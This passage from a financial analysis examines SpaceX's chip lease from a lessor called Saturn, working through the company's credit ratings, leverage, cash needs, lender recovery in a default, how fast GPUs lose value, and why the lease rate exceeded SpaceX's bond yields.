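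Cape Fear Advisors concluded that the ratings rest on "the spending being stoppable", and argued that borrowing to buy chips turns some of this spending into debt payments. This is a good argument, because SpaceX could have skipped the chips if demand was weak before it signed the lease, and now it has to pay for whatever the lessor buys. But the lease covers only $51.3 billion of equipment, which is about 10% of S&P's $495 billion spending total, or 21% of the discretionary half if all the leased chips belonged there.

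**Moody's** relied more on growth. It expected revenue and earnings to rise strongly through 2028, mainly because of Starlink, and cited $75 billion of computing contracts with Anthropic and Google as evidence that the AI business was about to improve, according to Euronews (2026). Because of the 90-day exits, only about $6.5 billion of that is committed at any one time. Moody's also warned that SpaceX depends heavily on Musk and that his voting power limits the board's independence. His control matters because the other two agencies' ratings assume that SpaceX will cut its spending if necessary, and Musk would have to agree to that.

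SpaceX has promised less about limiting its debt than some accounts imply. Basenor's *SpaceX Earns Investment-Grade Credit Ratings from S&P and Moody's*, a post on a retailer's blog, says SpaceX committed to a 2.0x leverage limit in its IPO filing. But the sentence that Treasury & Risk (2026) quoted from the filing says only that SpaceX aims to keep an investment-grade rating. Fitch's June announcement, reproduced in *SpaceX receives an investment-grade rating of BBB+ from Fitch Ratings* (2026), refers to a leverage target of 2x to 3x. If this is SpaceX's target, the company could meet it and still exceed Fitch's 2.5x limit.

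The commitment to issue shares is valuable because SpaceX could raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. It had about 13.6 billion shares in mid-October. At $144 each, the price on 28 October, the company was worth nearly $2 trillion, so it could have raised $50 billion by selling new shares worth about 2.6% of the company. At half that price, it would have had to sell about 5%. The risk is that SpaceX would need the money when investors had lost confidence in AI and didn't want to buy, but few companies with this much debt could raise so much by selling shares.

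### Rating decisions since the October announcement

Fitch kept its BBB+ rating of SpaceX on 28 October, two days after the company disclosed the deal. According to Moadel, Fitch said its forecast already included the computing capacity that the lease finances. There is no sign that S&P or Moody's has changed its rating since then.

Fitch based its decision on the October terms. The signed lease has more principal, but the extra amount adds only 0.1x to leverage at SpaceX's current earnings, so it probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

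Fitch's explanation weakens one of Cape Fear's calculations from earlier in October. The newsletter divided SpaceX's June debt by Fitch's 2027 leverage forecast of 1.9x and got annual EBITDA of about $20.2 billion. With that EBITDA, SpaceX could add only about $12.1 billion of debt before reaching 2.5x, and $40 billion is more than three times that amount. Cape Fear noted that this assumed SpaceX's debt would stay at its June level. If Fitch had instead assumed that SpaceX would borrow for the chips, 1.9x would imply EBITDA of about $43 billion. That is 22% above SpaceX's third-quarter pace, which is plausible after a quarter in which EBITDA more than doubled.

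Fitch could also have expected SpaceX to pay for the chips with cash, though its reported comments don't make this clear. In that case, the lease would raise SpaceX's gross debt above Fitch's forecast, but SpaceX would also keep more cash.

### Leverage before and after the lease

Gross leverage counts all of a company's debt, while net leverage subtracts cash first because the company could use it to repay lenders. The difference is modest for most companies but large for SpaceX, which had more than twice as much cash and securities as debt in September.

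Before the lease, SpaceX had $51.8 billion of net cash (cash minus debt). The lease adds $43.6 billion of debt and uses $7.7 billion of cash, which leaves about $0.5 billion of net cash. Net leverage is still zero, but gross debt more than doubles to $81.6 billion.

These figures assume all the chips arrived at the end of September, but SpaceX will spend a lot of its cash before they actually arrive. If it spends $37.5 billion in the fourth quarter, the middle of its forecast, and earns another $8.8 billion, it will have about $61 billion of cash left at the end of the year. Including the full lease, its net debt would then be about $28 billion.

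The result also depends on which period's earnings represent a normal year:

| Yearly EBITDA | Gross leverage before the lease | Gross leverage with the lease | Net leverage with the lease and fourth-quarter spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9.8 billion, S&P's earlier basis | 3.9x | 8.3x | 2.9x |
| $24.6 billion, the last two quarters doubled | 1.5x | 3.3x | 1.1x |
| $35.2 billion, the third quarter times four | 1.1x | 2.3x | 0.8x |

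The 8.3x in the first row updates Cape Fear's October estimate of 8.0x, which used S&P's EBITDA figure at the time. SpaceX has since earned almost that much EBITDA in a single quarter, so 8.3x is badly out of date. The last row may be too optimistic, because it holds only if SpaceX matches its best quarter so far in every future quarter.

Net leverage is the better measure of whether SpaceX could pay its debts today. But it subtracts cash that SpaceX already plans to spend on data centres, rockets and satellites, and each dollar spent raises net debt by a dollar. If the expansion goes ahead, net leverage will move towards gross leverage. S&P also subtracts cash, which explains how it could put SpaceX's adjusted debt at zero in June while expecting it to reach $132 billion two years later.

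Fitch's 2.5x limit applies to gross leverage, so it's the tighter constraint for now. With $81.6 billion of debt, SpaceX needs EBITDA of at least $32.6 billion a year to stay within it, or about $8.2 billion a quarter. It earned $8.8 billion in the third quarter. At that pace it could add only about $6.4 billion of debt before reaching the limit, and S&P expects it to borrow a lot more. Without Anthropic's $3.75 billion a quarter, gross leverage would be about 4.0x. Fitch would presumably give SpaceX some time to replace the income, since the limit applies to leverage that stays high.

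### Paying the rent and expanding at the same time

The best argument that SpaceX can afford the lease is that it could set aside the money now. The payments over the life of the lease total about $60 billion, roughly the cash SpaceX should have left at the end of 2026. If it stopped expanding, it could make every payment from savings even if the new chips earned nothing.

SpaceX plans to keep spending, though. S&P expects it to spend $495 billion by the end of 2028, including $73 billion to $78 billion in the last three quarters of 2026. That leaves roughly $400 billion for 2027 and 2028, or about $200 billion a year.

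The table below estimates whether SpaceX could get through 2027 without raising more money, using round assumptions rather than a forecast. It starts with $61 billion of cash and assumes that S&P's $200 billion includes the leased chips, so the lessor pays $43.6 billion of it. It also assumes that SpaceX pays about $10.5 billion of quarterly rent and $5 billion on its other debts, and it leaves out tax.

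| SpaceX's spending in 2027 | EBITDA stays at $35 billion | EBITDA doubles to $70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full plan, $200 billion | Runs out of cash, $75 billion short | Runs out of cash, $40 billion short |
| Without the discretionary half, $100 billion | $24 billion of cash left | $60 billion of cash left |

SpaceX would need new money for the full plan even if its earnings doubled. With the smaller plan, it could pay the rent and get through the year even if its earnings didn't grow. The rent makes little difference to either result because $10.5 billion is a small part of a $200 billion budget, so SpaceX's spending decisions matter far more than the terms of this lease.

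The lease helps with only part of SpaceX's budget. Cape Fear pointed out that money raised against a project can pay for only that project. The Apollo deal pays for chips, so SpaceX still has to find other funding for Terafab and its new launch site in Louisiana.

Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told investors in October that SpaceX was discussing "a number of available pools of debt capital" and was confident of keeping its investment-grade rating. SpaceX could borrow more and keep that rating if its earnings keep growing quickly. If earnings stall, it would have to slow its expansion, accept a lower rating, or sell shares.

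A smaller plan would be harder to sustain in 2028. With flat earnings and another $100 billion of spending, SpaceX would use up its remaining $24 billion within months, and it would no longer have a new chip lease to cover part of the cost. Cutting the discretionary half would therefore give SpaceX about a year before it needs higher earnings, deeper cuts or new investors.

SpaceX has good reasons to expect higher earnings. AI revenue grew more than ninefold in a year, and total third-quarter revenue beat analysts' forecast of $12.87 billion by 13%. But much of the growth came from a few large computing contracts that started around the same time, which can't happen every quarter. To keep growing at anything like this rate, SpaceX has to install and sell far more capacity, which is the purpose of the spending.

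S&P expects SpaceX's cash flow to be negative through the end of 2029. If the chips arrive on schedule, SpaceX will have made 11 or 12 of its 19 quarterly lease payments on each batch by then, so it would in effect be paying about 60% of the rent with money from shareholders and other lenders.

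## What protects the lenders if SpaceX stops paying

If SpaceX stops paying rent, Saturn can demand the money from SpaceX, and it can take back the chips and sell them or rent them out. The claim on SpaceX is enough to protect Saturn's lenders as long as SpaceX is solvent. If SpaceX went bankrupt, the lenders' losses would depend mostly on what the chips were worth by then.

### The claim on SpaceX

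A lender with "recourse" can go after the borrower's other assets if the collateral doesn't cover the debt. Not all chip lenders have this right. Cape Fear Advisors describes a CoreWeave loan from March as non-recourse, with customary exceptions. If Meta, which uses the equipment, stopped paying, those lenders could take the equipment but generally couldn't make CoreWeave cover a shortfall. CoreWeave guarantees several of its other loans. SpaceX's lease resembles the guaranteed loans because SpaceX owes the rent directly, whatever the chips earn.

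The hell-or-high-water clause strengthens this claim by making the rent unconditional. Rating agencies cited it as one reason for their high ratings of the notes, according to InternetUA's *Чи полетять чипи Nvidia в космос* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica. Moody's rated the notes A3 (also the name of the largest class of notes), and KBRA rated them A-. A3 is only one step above Moody's Baa1 rating of SpaceX, so the agency seems to think that the chips and the contract make Saturn's lenders a little safer than SpaceX's ordinary lenders. The clause doesn't help them if SpaceX has run out of money.

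SpaceX has disclosed very little about what happens in a default. Its December filing mentions "customary events of default", as Second Order by TKN reported, but the published terms don't list them or give the number of days SpaceX has to make up a missed payment. They also don't show whether a default on SpaceX's bonds or its Valor debt would count as a default on the lease. Many loan contracts have such a cross-default clause, and here it would let Saturn act before SpaceX missed a rent payment.

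If SpaceX defaulted after eight quarterly payments with every batch running, and Saturn demanded the whole balance, SpaceX would owe about $25.2 billion in principal. SpaceX couldn't pay that if it couldn't make the ninth payment of $2.8 billion, so the demand would mainly fix the size of Saturn's claim and give Saturn a strong position in negotiations.

### Who would control the chips in a bankruptcy

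Saturn owns the chips on paper, but a bankruptcy court might not treat it as their owner. Under American commercial law, a lease generally counts as a secured loan if the user can't cancel it and can buy the equipment at the end for a nominal sum. SpaceX's lease appears to meet both conditions, because ending it early costs the full outstanding balance plus a make-whole amount.

Under a true lease, a bankrupt company must either make up the missed rent and keep paying the agreed amount or return the equipment. With a secured loan, the bankruptcy filing stops the lender from repossessing the collateral without the court's permission. The court can then treat the debt as secured only up to the collateral's value and the rest as unsecured. The company may be able to keep the equipment and repay in full only the secured part, over time and on new terms. While it waits, Saturn could ask the court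 for payments to compensate for the chips' falling value, but it would have to argue about how fast that value was falling.

Bankruptcy law lets aircraft lessors and lenders repossess their aircraft after 60 days unless the airline catches up on its payments, but it gives owners of AI chips no such right. When Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, shut down in May 2026, KBRA expected all its aircraft to go back to their lessors.

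KBRA also rated five aircraft lease deals in which Spirit's planes made up between 2.4% and 11.5% of the portfolio. Those deals generally earned 1.4 to 1.8 times their debt payments, so they could lose one airline and still pay their lenders. But SpaceX is Saturn's only tenant, so Saturn would have no regular income if SpaceX stopped paying.

### The chips' value against the debt

Whether the chips cover the debt depends on how quickly SpaceX repays it and how quickly the chips lose value. Under the signed lease, SpaceX still owes 49% of a batch's original price after eight quarterly payments and 31% after twelve. If the chips lose 30% of their remaining value each year, they are worth 49% of the original price after two years and 34% after three, enough to cover the debt. At 20% a year, they are worth well over the debt, at 64% and 51%. At 40% a year, they are worth less than the debt, at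 36% and 22%.

The table shows the chips' value minus the debt, as a percentage of the chips' original price. A negative number means selling the chips wouldn't repay the lenders in full. The last two rows use the October terms, which had no initial rent and required one-twentieth of the principal to be repaid each quarter.

| Terms and date of default | Still owed | Chips lose 20% a year | Chips lose 30% a year | Chips lose 40% a year |
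| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December lease, after 8 payments | 49% | +15 | 0 | -13 |
| December lease, after 12 payments | 31% | +20 | +3 | -10 |
| October terms, after 8 payments | 60% | +4 | -11 | -24 |
| October terms, after 12 payments | 40% | +11 | -6 | -18 |

Because of the initial rent, the debt after two years is 11 points lower than it would have been under the October terms. The chips can lose about 30% of their value a year before they are worth less than the debt, compared with about 23% under the October terms. The difference in debt narrows to 9 points after three years because the December instalments are slightly smaller for each dollar of equipment.

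(The table assumes that SpaceX pays at the end of each quarter. If rent is due in advance, as secwatch.observer reported for the October terms, the eighth payment comes three months earlier, and the table shows the position just before the ninth.)

Suppose SpaceX defaults after two years and the chips have lost 40% of their value each year. On the full $51.3 billion of equipment, SpaceX owes Saturn $25.2 billion and the chips are worth $18.5 billion, which leaves Saturn with an unsecured claim for the other $6.8 billion. If SpaceX's unsecured creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, close to the long-run average for senior unsecured bonds, Saturn gets another $2.7 billion. Its lenders lose about $4.1 billion, or 16% of what they are owed.

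Subordinated lenders take that loss first. If Saturn has repaid both layers at the same pace, they still hold 9% of the debt, and senior lenders lose about 8%. If they hold 27%, senior lenders lose nothing.

These figures are optimistic in assuming that Saturn gets full market value for the chips. Even if the chips lost only 20% of their value a year, a rushed sale after two years at a 25% discount would bring in 48% of the original price, eliminating the 15-point cushion in the table.

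### How fast AI chips lose value

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in October that Nvidia's chips carry "the lowest" risk of any asset and stay productive for seven to eight years. Most lenders assume four years, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026).

SpaceX's lease falls between these views. After four years, SpaceX still owes 13% of the price, or $6.9 billion in total, and it makes the last payment on each batch after almost five. If the chips lose value evenly and are worthless after four years, they cover the debt for about the first two years and are worth less than the debt after that. If they lose value evenly over seven or eight years, they are always worth more than the debt.

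Huang has an obvious interest in the answer, and he has sounded much less confident about older chips before. In March 2025 he joked that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, you wouldn't be able to give away Hoppers, the generation that includes the H100. He was promoting Blackwell, so the joke isn't strong evidence of what he believed. But a new generation does reduce the value of the one before it, and Nvidia now aims to release one every year.

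In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI equipment over too many years, when Nvidia's product cycle was only two to three years. Nvidia replied that its A100 chips, which came out in 2020, were still heavily used.

Both can be right, because a chip can be in use and still be worth little. As KBRA (2026) argued in June, the main question for a lender is whether customers will keep using the chips at an attractive price, not just whether the chips still work. A chip that rents for $1 an hour after five years is productive in Huang's sense, but the rental income won't repay much debt.

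The evidence from rental prices is mixed. Amazon's cloud business cut its on-demand price for H100s by about 44% in June 2025, less than two years after it began offering them. That is a fall of about 27% a year, close to the 30% annual decline that would leave the collateral worth less than SpaceX's debt after two years. Amazon's original price was well above those of many competitors, so the cut may overstate the fall in the wider market. But Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that when one customer's contract for H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

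SpaceX's contracts suggest that rental prices for older chips held up in 2026. Anthropic probably pays at least $2.32 an hour per GPU at Colossus 1, where most of the chips are older. Many cloud companies charged about the same for an H100 in 2025. So rental prices seem to have fallen quickly as supply caught up with demand, then levelled off when computing power became scarce again. If that is right, a lender can learn more about a chip's value from the state of the market than from the chip's age.

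Resale prices would be more direct evidence, but there is little useful data. Used AI chips are mostly sold privately or in small lots, and the price of a single server is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for several hundred thousand GPUs.

Companies' accounts show how long they expect their servers to last, and these estimates also differ. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years in 2025. CoreWeave also moved to six years, citing better hardware, software and data centre design. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate for most servers to five and a half years. That month, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development.

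These estimates are weak evidence of what the collateral is worth. They reflect how long the company expects to use a server, but a lender needs to know what it would sell for halfway through that period. Managers also have some incentive to choose a long life, since it raises reported profit. That incentive is limited because a company that chose far too long a life would have to write off the remaining cost when it retired the equipment.

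Limited electricity could shorten the chips' economic life even when computing power is scarce. A data centre with a fixed power supply can earn more from new chips that do several times as much work per watt, so its owner might replace old chips that still make a profit. Saturn's chips will keep their value only if demand grows fast enough for customers to need both old and new chips.

Overall, a decline of 20% to 30% a year seems reasonable if computing power stays scarce. If it becomes plentiful, 40% is quite plausible.

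### Selling hundreds of thousands of chips at once

A default would probably come at a bad time to sell the chips. SpaceX is most likely to struggle with the rent if computing prices fall, and the same fall would make the chips less valuable. Cheaper computing could also lead Anthropic and Google to cancel their contracts, which would make both problems worse. A lender should therefore give more weight to the 40% column in the table than the overall chance of such a fall would justify.

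The sale would also push down the price. Only a few cloud companies, AI developers and governments could use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and they would know that Saturn had to sell. Some of SpaceX's other GPUs could come onto the market at the same time. To sell everything, Saturn would have to accept a price low enough to attract buyers who didn't particularly need more chips.

The chips would keep losing value while the lenders waited for a better price. At 30% a year, chips worth $25 billion would lose more than $700 million in the first month and about $4 billion in six months. A long dispute in bankruptcy court could therefore cost the lenders more than the initial rent covers.

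Chips are worth much more in a working data centre than in crates. The racks are heavy, need liquid cooling and depend on a fast network, so a buyer has to move them, install them and find a building with enough spare power before they earn anything. If computing power is short because too few buildings have enough electricity, a buyer without such a building has little use for more chips. A buyer who could take over the chips where they stand would have income almost immediately. As a rough illustration, 600,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour and are busy 80% of the time bring in $8.4 billion a year before the costs of power, buildings and staff.

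But Saturn doesn't own the buildings. According to InternetUA, Moody's expects the chips to run in American data centres, most of which SpaceX owns, operates and controls. Saturn would need the right to enter them, keep the power on and bring in another operator. KBRA lists the ease of replacing the operator among the main credit questions for AI computing deals. The published terms don't show whether Saturn has these rights, which could easily be worth more to the lenders than a few extra percentage points of initial rent.

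Lenders worried about where SpaceX might put the chips, though press coverage focused on space. The *Financial Times* reported that they had tried to stop SpaceX from launching the chips into orbit. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon’s Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an earlier proposal would have let them challenge a launch in court. SpaceX said it would use these chips on Earth, but *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) notes that the final contract may not guarantee this in writing. The risk of a launch seems small because SpaceX is designing different hardware for its satellites, and a locked data centre in Tennessee is a more realistic obstacle to recovering the chips.

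A default would therefore more likely lead to a new deal with SpaceX than to a sale. Saturn's chips would earn nothing without power, which SpaceX's buildings have, and SpaceX would need chips to earn anything from those buildings. If the chips had lost 40% a year for two years and a forced sale took another 25% off the price, Saturn would get about $14 billion for chips on which SpaceX still owed $25.2 billion. Its lenders would be better off accepting a reduced rent if it were worth more than the sale proceeds plus whatever they expected to recover from their unsecured claim.

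## What interest rate investors demanded, and why

SpaceX agreed to pay an average of 8.28% a year on the chip lease, five months after selling ordinary bonds at about 6%. Lenders with collateral usually accept a lower return, yet the lease rate was higher even though Saturn's lenders have a claim on the chips as well as SpaceX's promise to pay. Ordinary bondholders have only the promise. SpaceX's bonds fell in price during those five months, which explains some of the difference. Most of it seems to come from the chip deal itself, which was very large, unusual and probably hard to resell.

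### The June bond sale

SpaceX sold its first bonds on 23 June 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market listing, and raised $25 billion in five parts. *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (Lane, 2026) lists each part's size and coupon, which is the fixed interest a bond pays each year as a percentage of its face value.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Spread over US government debt at issue |
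| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.35% | about 1.06 points |
| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.65% | Not reported |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 1.4 points |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.6% | about 1.7 points (estimate) |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.65% | 1.75 points |

(The estimate for 2046 assumes that 20-year and 30-year government debt had about the same yield, 4.9%, which is what the terms of the 2056 bonds imply.)

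The coupons add up to $1.46 billion a year, or 5.9% of the total. SpaceX's effective rate of 6.03% is slightly higher, presumably because it includes the cost of selling the bonds.

SpaceX's interest bill rose when it sold $25 billion of bonds to replace a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until a company arranges permanent financing. The bridge loan cost only 4.58%, or about $900 million a year, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. In return, SpaceX no longer had to repay $20 billion by September 2027. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026) describes the sale as cutting Musk's interest bill from $1.8 billion a year to $1.5 billion, but it compares the bonds with old junk debt of X and xAI, which SpaceX had already repaid with the bridge loan.

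Demand was large but sensitive to price. The banks first suggested a spread of about 1.65 percentage points on the 10-year bonds and then cut it to 1.4, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026). Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that orders for all five parts peaked at almost $90 billion but fell by about a fifth, to $73 billion, by the time the deal priced. The remaining orders were 2.9 times the debt on offer, compared with an average of about four times for investment-grade sales that year.

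(Order books exaggerate demand, because investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. The drop is still informative, because these investors had already seen the company's accounts and changed their minds within hours.)

Even after the cut, SpaceX paid about 0.4 percentage points more than the average company with a BBB-range rating. Quartz (2026) compared SpaceX with Intel, which had a similar rating but whose 10-year bonds traded at a spread about half a point lower. SpaceX paid extra from its first day in the bond market, well before anyone reported the chip deal.

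### How the bonds traded by October

Two days after the sale, bondholders had lost about $305 million relative to government debt, or 1.2% of what they had paid. Lane reported that one large dealer was quoting a spread on the 30-year bonds as much as 0.28 percentage points wider than at issue. The spread on the 10-year bonds rose from 1.4 to more than 1.6 points, while the spread on the five-year bonds rose only from about 1.06 to 1.12, according to Connect CRE's *Inside SpaceX’s Rocky $25B Debt Debut*.

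A general fall in technology bonds explains only a small part of this. Nvidia had sold $25 billion of bonds that month, and the spread on its 20-year bonds had widened by only 0.08 points. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, blamed a "perfect storm" for the losses on SpaceX's bonds. The company's shares had lost more than $600 billion in value, the enlarged sale had left the market with a lot of bonds to absorb, and investors were still working out how to price such an unusual company.

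By 21 October, the day after SpaceX published its third-quarter results, the spread on the 2046 bonds had reached 2.64 points. 财联社 reported that it rose 0.09 points that day, even though the results beat analysts' forecasts, because SpaceX's heavy investment suggested more borrowing. The cost of insuring against a SpaceX default had risen earlier in the week.

By the estimate in the table, the spread had widened by about 0.9 percentage points since June. If government yields hadn't changed, the 2046 bonds would have yielded about 7.5%, and an investor who paid $100 for one in June could have sold it for roughly $90.

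Whether this counts as trading "like junk" depends on the bond. Bonds in the BBB range paid an average spread of about 1 point in June, and bonds in the BB range, the safest category of junk, paid a little under 2 points for most of 2025. SpaceX's 20-year bonds paid 2.64 points, more than either group. Even if the BBB average had risen by half since June, to about 1.5 points, they would still have been far above it.

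Much of the excess comes from the length of the bonds, though. Most junk bonds mature within ten years, and lenders usually want a wider spread for waiting longer. In June SpaceX paid about 0.6 points more to borrow for 20 years than for five. Subtracting that from 2.64 leaves about 2 points, close to the usual BB average. (The BB average was probably higher in October 2026, when credit markets were unsettled, which would make SpaceX look better by comparison.)

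SpaceX's five-year bonds had also held up better than its long ones in June. If that continued, their spread in October was between 1.3 and 2 percentage points, between the usual averages for BBB and BB. SpaceX's long bonds therefore traded roughly like the best junk bonds, but its five-year bonds probably didn't. xAI paid far more as an actual junk borrower in June 2025, when its fixed-rate notes yielded roughly 12%.

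### How the price of the chip debt changed

The first reports of the chip deal, on 6 October, did not include an interest rate. Over the next three weeks, the press published four figures for the return lenders would earn. SpaceX's own rate became public only in December.

DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported on 22 October, in *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread*, that the lowest-rated portion would pay about 8.3%. A safer portion, backed by some of SpaceX's chips, would probably pay about 7.75%. The next day, Bloomberg reported that swings in credit markets had led the parties to reopen the pricing, including an earlier mid-8% range for the subordinated debt. EconoTimes, which summarised both reports, added that the Apollo-backed lender Atlas SP was due to manage the entity that would buy the chips.

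On 26 October, with the rate still open, Hoffman put the cost of the most expensive portion at up to 8.75%.

| Date (2026) | Rate | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 23 October | Mid-8% range | Lenders' yield on the subordinated debt, in early talks | EconoTimes |
| 22 October | about 7.75% | Lenders' expected yield on the safer portion | DiMauro and Hoffman |
| 22 October | about 8.3% | Lenders' expected yield on the lowest-rated portion | DiMauro and Hoffman |
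| 26 October | Up to 8.75% | Lenders' yield on the most expensive portion | Hoffman |
| 4 December | about 8.28% | SpaceX's average rent rate | Second Order by TKN |

The 8.3% from October applied only to the riskiest portion of the debt, while the 8.28% in the lease is an average for the whole lease, so their similarity doesn't show that the interest rate hardly moved. If DiMauro and Hoffman's two figures had both held, and the rent rate simply passed them on, SpaceX would have paid 8.28% only if 96% of the debt was in the riskiest portion. With the 75-25 split between safer and riskier debt that a $30 billion and $10 billion deal would suggest, the average would have been about 7.9%.

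So either lenders got higher yields after 22 October, or the rent rate includes costs other than those yields. Hoffman's later figure, almost half a point above the earlier one, gives the first explanation some support. However, "up to" suggests a ceiling, and commitment letters often set one so that the borrower knows the worst case before the final sale.

The second explanation is also plausible, because Saturn has almost no income except what SpaceX pays. If Saturn raised all the money three months before the chips arrived, paid lenders 8% and earned 4% on the cash in the meantime, it would lose about $440 million. To recover that through interest on the lease, it would have to charge SpaceX about 0.4 percentage points more a year. A 1% arrangement fee would have the same effect. These costs look large as a yearly rate because SpaceX repays the principal so quickly that the average dollar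 is outstanding for only two and a half years.

The lenders' average yield is therefore probably somewhat below 8.28%. SpaceX may have covered some of these costs in other ways, such as through the initial rent, and Saturn may draw the money from investors in stages.

### Why the rate was so much higher than in June

Hoffman's headline attributes a premium of two percentage points to fears about AI. That figure comes from comparing the highest rate on the chip debt, up to 8.75%, with the highest rate on the June bonds, 6.65%. But these are quite different kinds of debt. The 6.65% bonds mature in 30 years, which partly explains their high rate, while the 8.75% applied to lenders who agreed to take losses before anyone else in the deal.

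SpaceX's five-year bonds are a better comparison because they are the closest in length to the lease. The lease's average rate is 2.93 percentage points higher than the rate on those bonds. Each point adds about $1.1 billion of interest over the life of the lease, so the gap costs SpaceX about $3.2 billion.

#### The fall in SpaceX's existing bonds

By 21 October, SpaceX's existing bonds were cheaper than in June, so investors had no reason to accept June's yields on new debt. The 20-year bonds' spread over government bonds had widened by about 0.9 percentage points. The five-year spread had probably widened by less, perhaps by as little as 0.2 points if it moved in the same proportion to the long bonds as it had in June. If government yields were unchanged, a widening of 0.2 to 0.9 points would have put the five-year yield between 5.6% and 6.3%.

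This leaves 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points of the gap unexplained. The unexplained part would be smaller if government yields rose between June and November, or if SpaceX's bonds fell further in the month between those October trades and the pricing of the notes.

SpaceX's bonds fell both because investors had become less eager to buy AI debt from anyone and because of concerns specific to SpaceX, and the two causes are difficult to separate. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, as saying that orders for the largest cloud companies' bonds fell from nearly 5 times the amount on offer in February to below 2 times by the summer. Even Amazon had to offer some extra yield in July. But SpaceX's bonds fell further than Nvidia's in June, and they fell again in October on news about SpaceX's own spending.

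#### The size of the deal

SpaceX raised $25 billion in June, and its lessor raised about $44 billion in November. Many funds limit how much they can lend against one company, whatever the rate. Some likely buyers may therefore have reached their limit on SpaceX risk, and the others would have known they could ask for a higher rate.

Investors also had reason to expect better offers later. JPMorgan estimated that SpaceX would raise $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030, an average of $75 billion a year, according to Fortune. Investors who expect that much new debt from one company have little reason to hurry, and each new sale could push down the price of the bonds they already own.

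#### The chips as collateral

If the chip notes differed from the June bonds only by adding a claim on $51.3 billion of equipment, they would carry a lower interest rate. Moody's rated the notes slightly higher than SpaceX itself, and lenders can pursue SpaceX for the rent whatever the chips are worth.

The collateral may still have affected the interest rate indirectly. Besides assessing the company, which is the main task with an ordinary bond, a lender that buys Saturn's notes has to study the lease, the trust, delivery dates and the resale market for GPUs. Most of that work would be new to a typical bond fund, and some funds would not bother. Lenders may also have disagreed with Moody's about how much the chips would be worth after a default, but even worthless collateral shouldn't make the notes much worse than an unsecured bond from the same company.

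#### Illiquidity

Investors can usually sell an ordinary corporate bond within a day, though perhaps not at a price they like. Part of a private loan is harder to sell, so lenders demand a higher interest rate. Managers of investment-grade private credit commonly advertise yields one to two percentage points above those of similar public bonds.

An illiquidity premium of that size would explain between two-fifths and all of the remaining gap. But $32 billion of Saturn's debt was in bonds, which should be easier to trade than a syndicated loan, so the upper end of that range seems too high for the deal as a whole. The upper end fits the October plan better, since most press reports at that point still described the deal as private credit.

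#### Doubts about SpaceX

The price of SpaceX's bonds already reflects some investors' doubts about the company, so counting those doubts again for the chip debt would exaggerate their effect. Lenders have little reason to think that a struggling SpaceX would be more likely to stop paying the lease than its bonds, because the chips produce much of its revenue and it would probably want to keep them. If lenders did think so, the doubts could matter more for the chip debt.

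SpaceX's weaker bonds explain perhaps 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of the 2.93-point gap. Illiquidity, the deal's size, its unfamiliar structure and Saturn's costs probably explain most of the rest. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that "AI fears" alone don't explain the gap. An equally large and unusual lease would have cost more than ordinary bonds even in a calm market.

SpaceX's choice of a lease supports this. If it could have sold another $44 billion of five-year bonds at 6%, it would have saved roughly $2.5 billion of interest. It presumably expected that selling so many more bonds would require a rate well above 6%, or it wanted to reserve bond sales for spending that nobody would finance through a lease. The lease also lets SpaceX raise money for chips that don't exist yet and start paying most of the rent only when they arrive.

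### How other borrowers' rates compare

The most useful comparison is CoreWeave, which also borrows to buy GPUs. It has a $4.3 billion loan that charges 3 percentage points above the overnight rate, which is roughly what banks pay to borrow for a day. CoreWeave's interest bill therefore rises and falls with the overnight rate, while SpaceX's rent rate is fixed at 8.28%.

Assuming the overnight rate averages 4% over the life of the loan, CoreWeave pays 7%. It would pay as much as SpaceX only if the overnight rate averaged 5.28%. The terms of SpaceX's bonds imply that five-year government debt yielded about 4.3% in June. SpaceX's rent rate is about 4 points above that yield, which is about one point more than CoreWeave's spread over the overnight rate.

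This is surprising, because CoreWeave mostly rents out GPUs and has no business like Starlink to fall back on. Several differences are possible reasons. CoreWeave's loan is a tenth the size of SpaceX's. In its August financing, CoreWeave also covered twice as large a share of the GPUs' cost itself as SpaceX does, and lenders with a bigger cushion can accept a lower rate. The headline spread also leaves out fees, which CoreWeave may have paid separately but SpaceX's rent rate may include. After allowing for these differences, SpaceX may have paid about the same as CoreWeave for similar risk, but it is hard to argue that it paid much less.

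| Debt | Rate | Fixed or floating | What lenders can claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX bridge loan, as of March 2026 | 4.58% | Not stated, usually floating | SpaceX's promise |
| SpaceX five-year bonds, June 2026 | 5.35% | Fixed | SpaceX's promise |
| SpaceX 30-year bonds, June 2026 | 6.65% | Fixed | SpaceX's promise |
| CoreWeave's $4.3 billion loan | about 7%, if the overnight rate averages 4% | Floating | Not compared |
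| SpaceX's chip lease, December 2026 | 8.28% | Fixed | SpaceX's promise and the chips |
| Valor's chip lease to SpaceX | about 9.8% | Estimated from interest paid | SpaceX's payments and the chips |
| xAI's notes, June 2025 | about 12% | Fixed | xAI's promise |

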